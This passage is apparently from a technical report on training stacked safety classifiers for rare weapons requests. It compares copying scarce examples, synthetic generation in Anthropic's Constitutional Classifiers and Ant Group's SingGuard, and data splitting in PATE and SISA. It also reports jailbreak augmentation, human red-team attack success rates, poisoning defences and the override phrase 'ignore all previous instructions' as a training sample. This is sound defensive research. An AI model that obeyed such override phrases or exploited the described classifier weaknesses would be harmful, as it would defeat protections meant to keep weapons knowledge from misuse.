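Credit-card researchers had used the copy design two decades before these theorems. In the 1999 paper where they simulated two banks exchanging fraud detectors, Chan and colleagues also experimented on Chase's transactions alone. Only 20% of those transactions were fraudulent, but the researchers found by trial that their programs saved the most money when trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate ones. To get that ratio without discarding any data, they divided each month's legitimate transactions into four parts and added all of that month's fraud cases to each part.

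The researchers made 32 subsets from eight months of training data. They trained four algorithms on each subset and combined the resulting 128 classifiers with a metaclassifier. They tested the combined classifier on a later month, when fraud would have cost about $1.5 million without any detection. The table shows the share of that loss each method saved, assuming the bank spent $50 investigating each alarm.

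| Method | Share of fraud in training | Losses saved |
|---|---|---|
| 128 classifiers on subsets with copied fraud cases, combined | 50% | 51% |
| Single classifier on one month, surplus legitimate transactions dropped (average of 10) | 50% | 44% |
| 32 classifiers on undivided months, combined | 20% | 39% |
| The bank's existing system | Unknown | 31% |
| Single classifier on one undivided month (average of 32) | 20% | 24% |

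The 51% against 39% result is weak evidence for copying, because the experiment wasn't designed to test it. Both sets of classifiers learned from all the fraud cases, but they differed in the ratio of fraud to legitimate transactions and in the number of classifiers. The researchers never tried dividing the fraud cases between the four subsets, which is the comparison a safeguard developer needs. A single classifier trained on one balanced month, with no copying, saved more than the combination of 32 trained on eight months at the original ratio, so much of the gain probably came from the ratio. The bank's system is also an uncertain benchmark. The researchers note that it had more training data and that its makers may have tuned it to a different measure of cost.

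In *Learning with Non-uniform Class and Cost Distributions*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Chan and Stolfo trained four algorithms on fraud, census and protein data. They varied the rare class from 10% to 90% of the training set and kept the set's size constant. As the rare class grew, the classifiers generally missed fewer cases of it and raised more false alarms, although one algorithm's results barely changed on the fraud data. Lowering a classifier's threshold produces the same trade-off. Because the number of rare examples also rose ninefold, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better ratio from the effect of more examples.

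Chan and colleagues also removed fraud cases from the data to make fraud rarer. When one in ten transactions was fraudulent, their method still clearly beat the bank's system. At one in a hundred it had no advantage, and at one in a thousand neither system saved any money. Given the size of the data set, one in a thousand would have left only about 270 fraud cases in the eight training months, fewer than the 400 weapons requests in the running example.

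The researchers attribute this to the cost of alarms. Their method did well when an investigation cost less than six times the average cost per transaction, and neither system was worth running when an investigation cost more than 24 times that average. The lack of savings at a fraud rate of one in a thousand shows only that catching fraud cost more than it was worth, and the classifiers may still have been detecting it. That conclusion doesn't carry over to weapons requests, because missing one could do vastly more harm than missing a card fraud. The experiment does show that copying the rare cases into every subset doesn't guarantee a useful detector when they are very scarce.

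### Choosing which harmless examples go with the copies

EasyEnsemble is a standard machine-learning method of this kind, introduced by Liu, Wu and Zhou in a 2008 paper on under-sampling. It draws several random samples of the majority class, each about as large as the minority class, and pairs each sample with all the minority examples. It then trains a group of classifiers on each pairing and combines them all. The main difference from the copy design is that the samples may overlap and needn't cover all the majority examples.

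*Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance* (Hosseininasab and Shugan, October 2026) studies data in which the rare class is under-recorded in some regions more than in others, a problem it calls localized minority imbalance. For example, small firms that go bankrupt may vanish from the records while those that survive remain, so bankruptcy among small firms looks rarer than it is. The paper's method uses a decision tree to divide the majority examples into groups with similar features, trains a classifier on each group together with all the minority examples, and averages the classifiers, weighted by performance. This is the copy design with the majority examples divided by kind instead of at random. The paper compares its method with others, including EasyEnsemble.

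To test it, they took eight data sets with nearly equal classes and deleted 95% of the minority examples from the training data, mostly those with low values of a randomly chosen feature. The sets had 2,100 to 7,900 records each, so perhaps 40 to 160 minority examples were left to train on, about as many as each layer would have if the 400 weapons requests were split among three to ten layers. They trained five types of classifier and tested them on data with no examples deleted.

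The paper's main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Classifiers trained on the undamaged data scored 0.91, while those trained on the damaged data with no correction averaged 0.35. EasyEnsemble raised the average to 0.50, and the paper's own method raised it to 0.58. Pairing all the minority examples with random groups of negatives also scored 0.50, so the choice of groups accounted for the extra 0.08. Reusing the surviving examples recovered less than half of the score lost to the deletion.

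The same paper also includes the comparison that the fraud researchers left out. In one version of its method, each classifier received only the minority examples from its own region. This version scored lower than giving every classifier all of them, so the copy design has support from experiments as well as theorems. However, the minority examples were split by region rather than at random, and the scores are for the combined classifiers, not each one alone. When minority examples were deleted evenly instead of by region, several standard methods did slightly better than the paper's method.

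### The copied examples become a shared source

In the copy design, every layer trains on the same 400 weapons requests. If the number of positives determines how precise a classifier is, nearly all of a layer's estimation error comes from which 400 requests the developer happened to collect. Layers of the same type, with ample negatives each, should therefore learn almost the same weights and miss almost the same requests, however the developer divides the harmless examples.

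The simulations by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. When each machine had few negatives, a single reweighted machine had an error of 0.121 and the average of 17 had 0.066, so the machines must have erred in different ways. When each had plenty, a single machine's error came close to that of the estimator trained on all the data, so the machines could not have differed much. Dividing the harmless examples makes the layers differ only when the shares are small enough to make each layer worse.

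Training every layer on all 400 examples gives each one the best recall those examples allow, but stacking similar layers may then add little. The layers would have to differ in some other way, such as by pairing a probe that reads activations with a classifier that reads text, as Anthropic's researchers did. A later section calculates the break-even point at which strong layers that fail together let through more requests than weaker layers that fail separately.

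A single labelling mistake can affect every layer or only one, depending on its direction. If an expert wrongly marks a vaccine researcher's question as a weapons request, the question is copied to every layer, and they all learn to flag others like it. If the expert marks a real weapons request as harmless, it joins the negatives and goes to one layer, which limits the damage. Making that second mistake repeatedly, as the careless team did in the earlier example, is worse because it puts wrong labels into every layer's share. Separate labelling teams would contain both kinds of mistake.

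Giving every layer all the positives also weakens Levine and Feizi's guarantee against planted examples. An attacker who plants a text labelled harmless still affects only one layer, but removing or altering any of the 400 positives changes every layer's training data.

Separate labelling teams can't make up for examples that were never collected. Hosseininasab and Shugan show that uneven recording shifts the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an example is positive, by an amount that depends on the example's features. Suppose weapons requests disguised as coursework are a tenth as likely to enter the pool as harmless coursework questions. A request with a 50% chance of being a real threat would then appear from the data to have a 9% chance. This distortion affects every layer in the copy design, as it would if the same pool were split at random.

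The paper also proves that the training data alone can't reveal the distortion, because the records could look the same whether such requests are rare or the developer rarely collects them. A test set drawn from the same pool has the same gap. In the paper's experiments, classifiers trained on the damaged data scored higher in the well-recorded regions than those trained on the full data, but did much worse overall. This problem is probably severe for weapons data. A developer finds most real requests because a safeguard flagged them or a hired attacker wrote them, so the pool is likely to be thinnest for the requests that current safeguards miss. Under the copy design, every new layer would train on that same pool.

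## The case for filling the gap with synthetic examples

Fully splitting the real weapons requests leaves each layer with too few examples, and copying them gives every layer the same ones. Synthetic examples would avoid both problems. If a language model can write realistic weapons requests on demand, each layer can have as many examples as it needs, and the developer has no reason to divide the real ones. The strongest form of this argument is that a classifier needs no real weapons requests in its training data.

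### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers come close to that limit, since all the harmful training data that Sharma and colleagues describe is synthetic. Generation starts from a constitution, which lists in plain English what the classifier should and shouldn't flag. The published example, for chemical weapons, lists harmful topics such as obtaining the most tightly controlled chemicals, producing them, turning them into weapons and evading export controls. The harmless topics include ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. They also include serious crimes that don't involve chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to flag only chemical weapons requests. A few harmless topics, such as purifying natural gas, resemble the harmful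 ones, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on single words.

Generating the synthetic examples requires a model that will write dangerous text. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This model writes questions across all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model deletes accidental refusals, because a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

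The developers then multiply the examples by translating them into other languages, rewording them, changing the instructions that precede the conversation and applying known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. Each variation keeps the original label, so one generated question can become many labelled examples without more expert work. The rest of the training set is ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from outside contractors rather than from users' conversations.

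An earlier version was also trained on attacks that a model invented from descriptions of known ones. Sharma and colleagues left these attacks out of the training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers, because the same process produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisier. They warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse.

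Training differs between the two classifiers. The input classifier reads each request inside a template that explains the task and breaks off just before the verdict, and it learns to supply the verdict. The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system can stop the answer there. For an answer of *T* tokens with label *y*, training minimises

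λ · *L*(text) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy described earlier. *L*(text), weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it discourages overfitting. During training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the estimate at that token to the highest estimate so far, because once the classifier is in use, a single high score ends the answer.

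Both classifiers start from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that has had only basic training on text. Versions that Anthropic had trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training taught them a different definition of harm. For instance, they might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Finally, the team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most test attacks within set limits on false alarms. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. The limit was 5% for single WildChat questions and for a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

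Real attacks still matter in this process, mainly as a guide to revising the constitution. When testing exposes a weakness, the developers revise the constitution and generate new examples from it. One real request of an unfamiliar kind could therefore lead to thousands of training examples, whereas in a full split it would be a single example used to train one layer.

### More data, more variations, larger models

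Sharma and colleagues also tested what improves these classifiers by changing one factor at a time and measuring recall on attacks at a fixed false-positive rate.

Recall rose consistently with model size across five sizes trained on the same data, and the larger input classifiers lost less recall on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Training Haiku classifiers on larger portions of the data brought what the paper calls "substantial improvements". Using more kinds of variation, such as translation and rewording, generally helped too, in a test that used a quarter of the usual training data.

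In Wang's analysis, the number of positives determines how precisely a classifier can learn, and here generated positives make up for the missing real ones. However, a larger portion of the data also contains more harmless examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the positives.

More variations of an example, such as translations of a question about buying a restricted chemical, give the classifier new wording but no new subject. They may replace the variety of phrasing in real requests, but they can't supply a topic that the constitution leaves out. A larger model probably helps because it starts with more information about chemistry and phrasing, so it needs less further training.

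Generated harmless examples also helped. Adding examples written from the harmless half of the constitution improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, compared with using the contractors' harmless text alone. They help the classifier learn the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so the developer can set a threshold that catches more attacks without refusing harmless questions. This complicates the copy design, which assumes that harmless examples are plentiful enough to divide. Most are, but harmless requests that closely resemble weapons requests may be nearly as scarce as actual weapons requests, and a developer might have to copy or generate those too.

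A developer with a few dozen examples could also skip training and put them in the prompt of a large general model. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using examples from their training set. Adding examples generally helped but made every check longer and more expensive, and the version with 32 examples still didn't match a smaller trained classifier.

### Tests against generated and human attacks

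The team tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on attacks aimed at ten chosen questions, including 5,681 attempts that used methods that were not among the training variations. On these held-out attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% on its own and about 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

False positives were more common on technical questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the problem is partly the model's limited understanding of chemistry and that more examples alone may not fix it.

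Tests with human attackers come closer to measuring recall on real examples. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the earlier version and try to get answers to ten weapons questions. About 183 of them took an active part, working for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and no report contained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model gives. On a sample of their prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded when the model had only its own refusals to protect it. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. So the two classifiers stopped roughly 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

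That version was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version refused an acceptable 1.74% and did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had written those prompts to defeat the later version. Success also varied widely by question. Only four of 113 reports contained a useful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. An average over the ten questions hides these differences, and the test can't measure recall on weapons topics outside those ten.

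### Seventy-four models as authors

By 2026 other developers were generating safety data on a much larger scale. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at the Chinese company Ant Group to protect AI agents, which are systems that can run code, open files and use other tools. The threats include malicious code, data theft and attempts to hijack the agent, but not weapons. The team defined 185 narrow variants of these threats and had 74 open-source language models write examples of each.

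Every harmful example is paired with a harmless one in similar words. For instance, a command to ignore all previous instructions might be paired with a user's request to forget the last question and change the subject. The pairs serve the same purpose as the near-miss entries in Anthropic's harmless constitution.

The pipeline has four stages:

1. Each model writes pairs from the definition of a variant, without seeing any examples.
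2. The models write new pairs based on a selection of the first results, and the team keeps about 1,000 per variant, balanced across the 74 models.
3. A translation model puts the examples into 132 other languages, with each example going into Chinese and one more.
4. A larger model labels everything again, and the team discards any example on which it disagrees with the existing label.

A separate model also checks the labels after each of the first three stages.

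Some categories stayed small even with generation on this scale. The finished data has about 175,000 examples of attempts to steal sensitive information but only 13,500 of resource abuse, meaning requests designed to exhaust a system's computing power.

The largest model caught 98.6% of harmful requests in a test set written with much the same pipeline. It caught 97.6% in a second set, adapted from five outside research collections, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 86%.

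The system was much worse at identifying the kind of threat in the outside data. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92% over the five request categories in the team's own test and 76% in the outside test. The 76% leaves out resource abuse, the system's rarest category, for which the outside data had only two examples, too few to show how well the system detects it. A request filed under the wrong category still gets blocked, so the drop doesn't mean that more attacks got through. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports F1 scores for each category, and its outside test uses prompts from research benchmarks, so it doesn't measure recall on rare, real attacks. The team also acknowledges that its scores may be inflated, because it created the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three tests.

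Adding the second-stage examples to the first nearly doubled the training data for requests, from about 485,000 to 935,000, but raised the largest model's overall F1 on the outside data only from 90.2% to 91.3%. By that point, the developer probably needed different kinds of examples more than additional ones.

Generated data can still be very useful where a classifier has never learned a category. The team trained small extra classifiers on top of Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, without altering the original model. Recall rose from 53% to 94% on the team's own test and from 87% to 97% on the outside data, where precision fell by about two points. Llama Guard 3 was not designed for most of these threats, so the experiment compares training on generated examples with little or no relevant training. A weapons classifier with 100 real examples would start from a stronger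 baseline.

### Using GPT-4 to fill thin categories

Synthetic fill, as defined in the running example, mixes real examples with generated ones. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) uses this mix for a program that searches an organisation's files for sensitive or malicious documents and sorts them into seven categories, such as medical, financial and confidential, and 51 subcategories.

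One public database of software vulnerabilities provided 50,000 of the initial dataset's roughly 117,000 examples. Dobrovolskyi capped every subcategory at 5,000 examples and had GPT-4 write more for those with few examples. Of the 78,358 examples in the final set, 50.7% were synthetic additions and another 7.8% were generated hard cases, such as dangerous documents that look safe.

On a synthetic test of 1,000 documents, recall was 95% to 100% for six categories and 68% for medical documents. Dobrovolskyi also tested the model on 500 documents from public collections and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

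| Source of test documents | Number | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability descriptions | 100 | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Government cybersecurity publications | 80 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Medical transcriptions | 100 | 100.0% | 82.0% |
| Records with personal information | 80 | 67.5% | 100.0% |
| Phishing emails | 60 | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Enron company emails | 80 | 81.2% | 83.8% |
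| All | 500 | 86.6% | 93.8% |

The medical transcriptions came from a collection that Dobrovolskyi kept entirely out of training, and they are the only source on which fine-tuning made the model worse. The model was trained on documents from the other five collections, though not the ones it was tested on. Its overall score of 93.8% is therefore better evidence of how it handles new documents from familiar sources than from unfamiliar ones.

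None of the large real sources in the training data covers medical records. Three small sources, with 253 examples in total, might include a few, so GPT-4 must have written nearly all the medical examples. The classifier put all 18 transcriptions it misclassified in the personal-information category. From GPT-4's examples, it seems to have learned a boundary between medical and personal information that didn't match the labels on the real documents. This may matter little in practice, because a filter that blocks both categories would still have stopped the transcriptions.

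The public test covers only four of the seven categories. Dobrovolskyi found no public test data for credentials, financial files or confidential files, because the law prevents people from sharing leaked passwords, companies keep financial documents private and classified papers are by definition unpublished. The only recall figures for those categories, 96% for credentials and 100% for the other two, come from synthetic documents. Weapons requests present the same difficulty, because a category with few real training examples usually has few real test examples too.

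The results are weaker for subcategories, which GPT-4 was meant to fill. The fine-tuned model chose the right subcategory about half the time, much better than the 19% before fine-tuning. The 95% score on the seven broad categories does not reflect this weakness.

### The nuclear classifier's synthetic test

Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows how synthetic examples can help when secrecy prevents sharing real ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs serves roughly the same purpose as a constitution. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples the agency supplied, used the agency's feedback to refine the classifier, and repeated the cycle to improve precision.

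Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. All three figures can be true only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If the test used roughly 300 prompts, as FedScoop reported, about 80 were harmless and about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. At that rate, nearly every flag in ordinary traffic would be a false alarm, because conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones used to refine the classifier. If Axios is right that it was also trained on synthetic prompts,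 the test may partly measure how well the classifier recognises the style of the prompt generator.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team. This is encouraging because the red team didn't know the classifier was running, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent or how many got past it, so there is no recall figure for real requests. Anthropic says its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

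### Keeping the real examples for testing

The developer in the running example could train all four layers on generated weapons requests and keep all 400 real ones for testing, instead of adding 300 generated requests to each layer's 100 real ones. Because no layer would have been trained on the real requests, the developer could run each one through the whole stack and count how many got past every layer. The full split and the copy design allow this only if the developer holds some real examples back from training.

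Generated examples also let each team have its own set without passing around users' conversations or classified material, and they let a developer respond to a new threat by editing the policy instead of waiting for real cases. But generated weapons text still needs the same security as real examples, and the layers may share blind spots if they use the same generator or policy text.

Adding generated examples can also make a classifier's existing threshold unsuitable. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) had a model write 10,000 difficult examples and used them to train a small classifier further. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but a measure of how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds rose from 0.74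 to 0.78. The classifier had apparently become better at telling the two apart, but its scores had shifted relative to the old threshold. A developer should therefore reset the threshold on real harmless traffic after adding generated examples.

Ilin and colleagues also found that a generator can produce wrong labels in bulk. When they rewarded it for examples that were difficult for the classifier, it began writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text, because a wrong label is hard to predict. They discovered the problem by reading the output.

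Even with correct labels, a generated positive is as useful as a real one only if it resembles what real users ask. Suppose a layer trained on all 400 real requests, as in the copy design, has a typical error of 1 in its weights. By Wang's rule, a layer trained on 100, as in a full split, has an error of 2. Training on a very large generated set would remove nearly all the random error, but any systematic difference between generated and real requests would still shift the weights away from their correct values, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't reduce that shift. If the shift is 1.5, the layer trained on generated requests is better than one in a full split but worse than one in the copy design. If the shift is 2.5, it is worse than both.

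None of these projects measured that effect for weapons requests. Measuring it would mean training one classifier on 400 real requests and another on 100 real and 300 generated ones, then testing both on real requests left out of both training sets.

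## How far detection of the rare category falls when its examples are split

The copy design and synthetic fill are worth their drawbacks only if a full split seriously harms detection of weapons requests. That harm is easy to overlook because the overall figures hardly change.

### An average that barely moves

Suppose a layer trained on all the data catches 95% of ordinary harmful requests and 90% of weapons requests. After the developer splits the data between two layers, each catches 94% of the ordinary requests and 75% of the weapons requests. The table applies these invented rates to a test set with the same mix as the 10,000 harmful requests in the running example.

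| Requests caught by one layer | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful (9,600) | 9,120 (95%) | 9,024 (94%) |
| Weapons (400) | 360 (90%) | 300 (75%) |
| All harmful (10,000) | 9,480 (94.8%) | 9,324 (93.2%) |

Each layer now misses 100 weapons requests instead of 40, but overall recall drops by only 1.6 percentage points, of which the weapons requests account for 0.6. A developer who saw only overall recall couldn't tell this apart from a slight general decline, because overall recall would also be 93.2% if weapons recall had stayed at 90% and ordinary recall had slipped to 93.4%. If ordinary recall had risen by 0.6 points instead of falling, overall recall wouldn't have shown the weapons loss at all.

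Splitting has little effect on detection of the ordinary category because each layer still has about 4,800 examples of it. It is less clear that weapons recall would fall by 15 points. Under the rough rule from the case for copying, halving the positives doubles the gap between a classifier's recall and its best possible recall. A classifier with 90% recall is at most ten points below its best, so the rule predicts a fall to 80% at worst. Recall would fall further only if the rule failed or if splitting left a layer with no examples of some kinds of weapons request.

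### Kinds of request that one layer never sees

Weapons requests differ widely. One might be about growing a pathogen and another about evading export controls, and a classifier trained only on requests like the first may not recognise the second.

Suppose the pool has *m* examples of one sub-type, and the developer assigns each example to one of two layers at random. All of them go to the first layer with probability (1/2)^*m*, and to the second with the same probability, so one layer gets none with probability 2^(1−*m*). That is 50% for two examples and 12.5% for four. The figures are very slightly lower if the developer splits the pool into exactly equal halves.

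If each of *m* examples is assigned at random to one of *K* layers, any given layer gets none with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*m*, so these gaps become much more common as the number of layers grows.

| Examples of the sub-type in the pool | Chance that at least one of two layers has none | Chance that at least one of four layers has none | Average number of the four layers with none |
|---|---|---|---|
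| 2 | 50% | 100% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 91% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 38% | 0.4 |
| 16 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 0.04 |

Assigning requests by source makes gaps even more likely. If the *m* examples came from *g* attackers, and each attacker's requests stay together, *g* replaces *m* in the formula. If one attacker sends ten variants of a trick, all ten go to the same layer and the other layer gets none.

How far recall falls depends on how many weapons requests belong to sub-types with few examples. Suppose 100 of the 400 examples belong to 50 sub-types with two examples each. If the examples are split between two layers, each layer gets no examples of about a quarter of those sub-types, which make up about 6% of all weapons requests. If a layer's recall on these requests fell from 90% to 30%, its tail recall would fall by nearly four points. Adding the ten-point maximum from the rough rule gives about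 14 points, so a drop from 90% to 75% is close to the worst case under these assumptions.

The loss could be smaller, because a classifier can sometimes recognise a new sub-type from its resemblance to others. Each sub-type in the pool is also in at least one layer's training share. But where a sub-type is missing from one share, the stack may have only one effective check on it instead of two.

### Strict thresholds make the loss larger

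Safeguards run at very low false-positive rates, such as the 0.1% that Anthropic's researchers chose. At these rates, recall can fall a lot when a classifier becomes slightly worse at separating harmful from harmless requests.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and those of weapons requests follow another of the same width, centred *d* standard deviations higher. If the threshold is *t* standard deviations above the harmless average, recall is Φ(*d* − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its centre. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher *t*.

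If *d* falls from 4.37 to 3.76 when the examples are split, detection of the rare category falls from 90% to 75% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as in the example.

| False-positive rate | Recall before the split | Recall after the split | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.05% | 86.0% | 68.2% | 17.8 |
| 0.01% | 74.3% | 51.8% | 22.5 |

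The same classifier loses about one point of recall at a lenient threshold and more than 20 at a very strict one. The chance that a random weapons request scores above a random harmless one, a common measure of ranking, would fall only from 99.9% to 99.6%. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and assuming they do is least reliable at the extremes, so the table illustrates the pattern and is not a forecast.

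A layer trained on few positives also tends to make mistakes that matter at strict thresholds. Suppose many of one layer's 200 weapons examples came from an attacker who writes in formal laboratory English. The layer may learn to treat that style as a sign of danger and give high scores to ordinary scientists. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only 1,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, and a few thousand laboratory questions could use up that allowance. The developer then has to raise the threshold, and the layer misses weapons requests written in a different style.

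Stacking layers raises each layer's threshold further. If either of two layers can block a request, and the stack may block only 0.1% of harmless requests, each layer can block only about 0.05% of them, unless the layers tend to block the same ones. In the table, lowering a layer's limit from 0.1% to 0.05% reduces its recall by four points before the split and seven after it. This happens in every design, but weak layers lose more recall.

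### A rare digit and 250 teachers

Privacy research has directly tested what happens to a rare class as its examples are split among more classifiers. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for learning from sensitive records without exposing them. The developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one classifier, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on the label of each item in a public, unlabelled data set. The developer adds random noise to the vote counts, gives each item the label with the highest resulting count, and trains a final classifier, the student, on the labelled items. Each record affects only one teacher's votes, so the noise can hide its influence.

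Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit, and varied the number of teachers.

| Teachers | Images of the digit 8 per teacher | Images of each other digit per teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | Worse than with 10 teachers |
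| 10 | 50 | 500 | Best |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | Worse overall, with a wider gap between 8 and the other digits |
| 250 | 2 | 20 | Accuracy on 8 close to zero |

The experiments also used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 2,500 images of 8 and 5,000 of most other digits. Accuracy on the 8s was close to zero with 100 teachers, even though each teacher had about 25 of them. Accuracy was still below 5% in the main SVHN experiments, where each of 50 teachers had about 50 images of 8. The number of examples a classifier needs therefore depends heavily on the task, so a figure from handwritten digits can't serve as a general minimum.

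The best result came with ten teachers, but this may not show that splitting the data helps, because Uniyal and colleagues describe the result with one teacher as noisy. The noise that PATE adds on purpose may explain why. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that this noise changes the outcome of a vote. If all *k* teachers agree, the chance is 1 − Φ(*k*/(√2·σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 50, a value used in some of the paper's experiments, the chance is about 49% with one teacher, so that teacher's label would be almost random however well it had learned. The chance falls to about 44% with ten teachers and 1.7% with 150.

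Safeguards add no such noise, so they don't get this advantage from having several teachers. Tran and colleagues found that adding teachers narrowed the gap in privacy-related harm between groups, but that very large ensembles could be less accurate. They believe accuracy drops because each teacher has less data.

The near-zero results are also partly due to the vote. In an invented example with only two possible labels, suppose 51 classifiers each catch 40% of weapons requests and make mistakes independently. A majority vote catches only about 7% of the requests. If each classifier catches 60%, the vote catches about 93%. A modest drop in the recall of individual classifiers can therefore cause a much larger drop in the recall of the vote. In a safeguard stack, where one flag is enough, four independent layers with 40% recall would catch 87%. Recall on a rare category should therefore fall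 much more gradually in a stack than it did in PATE.

A classifier can still have too few examples to learn from. *REDUCR* (2023) presents a method for training on a selected part of the data while protecting the worst-performing class. In one experiment, the selected rare classes made up 0.25% or 0.5% of the data, which left about 6 or 12 examples in each pass through the training set, too few for good performance on those classes. The developer in the running example would have to split its weapons examples across 32 layers before each layer had only about 12, and no published safeguard stack uses nearly that many layers. But a single sub-type of weapons request can have that few examples before any split.

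### Accuracy and the number of examples per class

Machine unlearning provides more evidence on how performance declines when classifiers divide their data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It lets a company delete a person's data without retraining everything:

1. The company divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one classifier on each.
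2. It divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the classifier before each new slice.
3. The classifiers vote on each new item.
4. When someone asks for deletion, the company removes their record and retrains only the affected classifier, starting from the last copy that had not yet used the slice containing the record.

Steps 1 and 3 resemble Levine and Feizi's defence against planted examples, and they share its drawback that each classifier learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to each shard having fewer examples per class, and in their plots accuracy fell as the number of examples per class fell.

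On two simple tasks, SVHN and a set of shopping records, splitting the data into 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. With more than 20 shards, accuracy on simple tasks fell by over five points. These tests also involved deleting many examples, which made the shards even smaller.

ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. With twenty shards, each classifier had about 64 photographs per class, and top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19 points. Across the ImageNet tests, it fell by an average of 16 points from 92.9%. Averaging the classifiers' scores instead of counting their votes reduced the average loss to about 12 points.

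Each safeguard layer acts alone, so splitting the examples would hurt it more than the accuracy of a voting group suggests. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the vote of all the shards was consistently more accurate than a single model trained on one shard's worth of data. The near-zero results from PATE, however, probably overstate how fast a stack of layers would fail.

Bourtoule's team grouped records by how likely their owners were to request deletion, which produced 19 shards of unequal size. Accuracy was 94.4%, slightly below the 95.7% for even shards. Assigning weapons requests by source would probably lower accuracy similarly, because some attackers send far more requests than others, so one layer could end up with many fewer examples than another.

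The paper suggests copying some data into several shards, much like the copy design, but leaves this remedy for future work. In unlearning, each copy adds another classifier to retrain after a deletion. A safeguard developer would have that problem only if someone asked for a weapons request to be removed from the training data.

### Splitting data between language models

Safety classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so they may need fewer labelled examples. Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, applied SISA to BERT, an early language model. They kept most of the model fixed and trained only adapters, small added modules amounting to 1% to 5% of its parameters. Each task had 48,000 training examples, and splitting them into five shards left 9,600 in each.

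| Task | Accuracy without splitting | Accuracy with five shards |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive or negative | 93% | 92% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 82% | 80% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75% | 70% |

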